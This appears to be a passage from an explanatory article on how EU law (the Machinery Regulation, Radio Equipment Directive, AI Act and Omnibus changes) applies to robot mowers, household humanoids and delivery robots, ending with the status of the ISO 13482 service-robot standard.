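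A robot mower almost certainly falls within the new regulation, despite the exclusion for household appliances. The old directive had a similar exclusion, and the Commission's guide to it counted vacuum cleaners as household appliances but left electric garden machinery under the machinery rules. The expert group still deals with standards for garden shredders and ride-on mowers. The title of the international mower standard begins "Household and similar electrical appliances", but that title doesn't determine the law's scope.

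A household humanoid is the most difficult case. NEO folds laundry in private homes and has Wi-Fi and 5G, so 1X could reasonably call it a household appliance under the Radio Equipment Directive. But "household appliance" usually means a machine for a particular chore, whereas a humanoid walks, carries things and may learn new tasks. The recitals also describe this kind of machine as a reason for the new law. The text still allows 1X's argument, though it would be strange to exempt a 30 kg robot that can fall on a child from rules that apply to a mower. A company that rents out its own cleaning robots by the hour would have a weaker case, because its use is commercial even in people's homes.

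The regulation's exclusion for household appliances does not apply to delivery robots. The regulation also excludes vehicles that need EU type approval, the official authorisation of a vehicle model, but it covers robots that don't need this approval. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer even if it never sells one. The recitals exempt risks from circulation on public roads. Running a red light in Tallinn seems to be such a risk, but a battery fire does not. A robot stuck on a pavement is harder to classify, partly because the regulation doesn't specify whether a pavement is a public road.

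| Robot | Does the Machinery Regulation apply? | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Home vacuum with Wi-Fi | No | Radio Equipment Directive |
| Hotel vacuum | Probably | Radio rules if it has Wi-Fi |
| Robot mower | Almost certainly | Radio rules if it has Wi-Fi or a mobile connection |
| Household humanoid | Disputable | Radio Equipment Directive |
| Delivery robot without type approval | Yes, with an exception for road risks | National traffic law and radio rules |

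Robots covered by the exclusion still have to be safe. The Radio Equipment Directive applies the Low Voltage Directive's safety aims without its minimum voltage, and since August 2025 it has required many internet-connected devices to protect personal data. This data-protection requirement is closer to the problem with the DJI Romo than anything in the Machinery Regulation. But neither directive requires a supervisory function, a defined movement space or a year of safety-decision data, so the owner of a connected vacuum gets these only if the maker chooses to provide them.

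### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems. Such a system must record events automatically, and its provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. People must be able to oversee and stop the system, and an organisation that uses it must assign competent people to do so. Someone who uses a robot privately at home doesn't have that last duty.

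The European Union has postponed these AI Act duties in the Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, robots covered by the regulation are subject only to its existing rules on supervision and records.

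EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives examples of AI that could have been subject to both laws, including a camera system that detects people. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the EU as saying the change was meant to avoid such overlaps.

The Omnibus lists the duties that the new machinery requirements must reflect, including automatic logging, design for human oversight, the provider's storage of logs and the reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out the article that requires users to assign people to oversight. Machines will therefore have to be designed so that someone can supervise them, but unless the Commission goes further than the list, EU machinery law still won't require companies to assign anyone to do so.

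The new requirements will also not cover many robots. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product must be assessed by an outside body. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that chooses how to fold a towel would normally be exempt, but the network that keeps a humanoid upright would not be, since a fall could injure someone.

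The second condition again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions if their behaviour is self-evolving. If the term excludes networks that stay unchanged after training, many humanoid makers could assess their own safety software, and the AI requirements might never apply to it.

A humanoid that counts as a household appliance could instead come under the AI Act through the Radio Equipment Directive, which remains among the laws whose products the Act regulates directly. The Act could then apply from August 2028. But under the Omnibus, outside assessments that concern only matters such as radio interference do not count towards high-risk status, so a required test of a humanoid's 5G antenna would not by itself make the robot high-risk.

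### The service-robot standard

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that they meet legal requirements. The current edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the final draft of a second edition for personal and commercial robots. The draft covers physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control systems that keep a robot safe. It still excludes industrial and medical robots.

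According to DPS, Albania's standards body, ISO registered the draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. It was still awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft may also be of limited use for delivery robots. The 2024 version contained no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *Robotics*.
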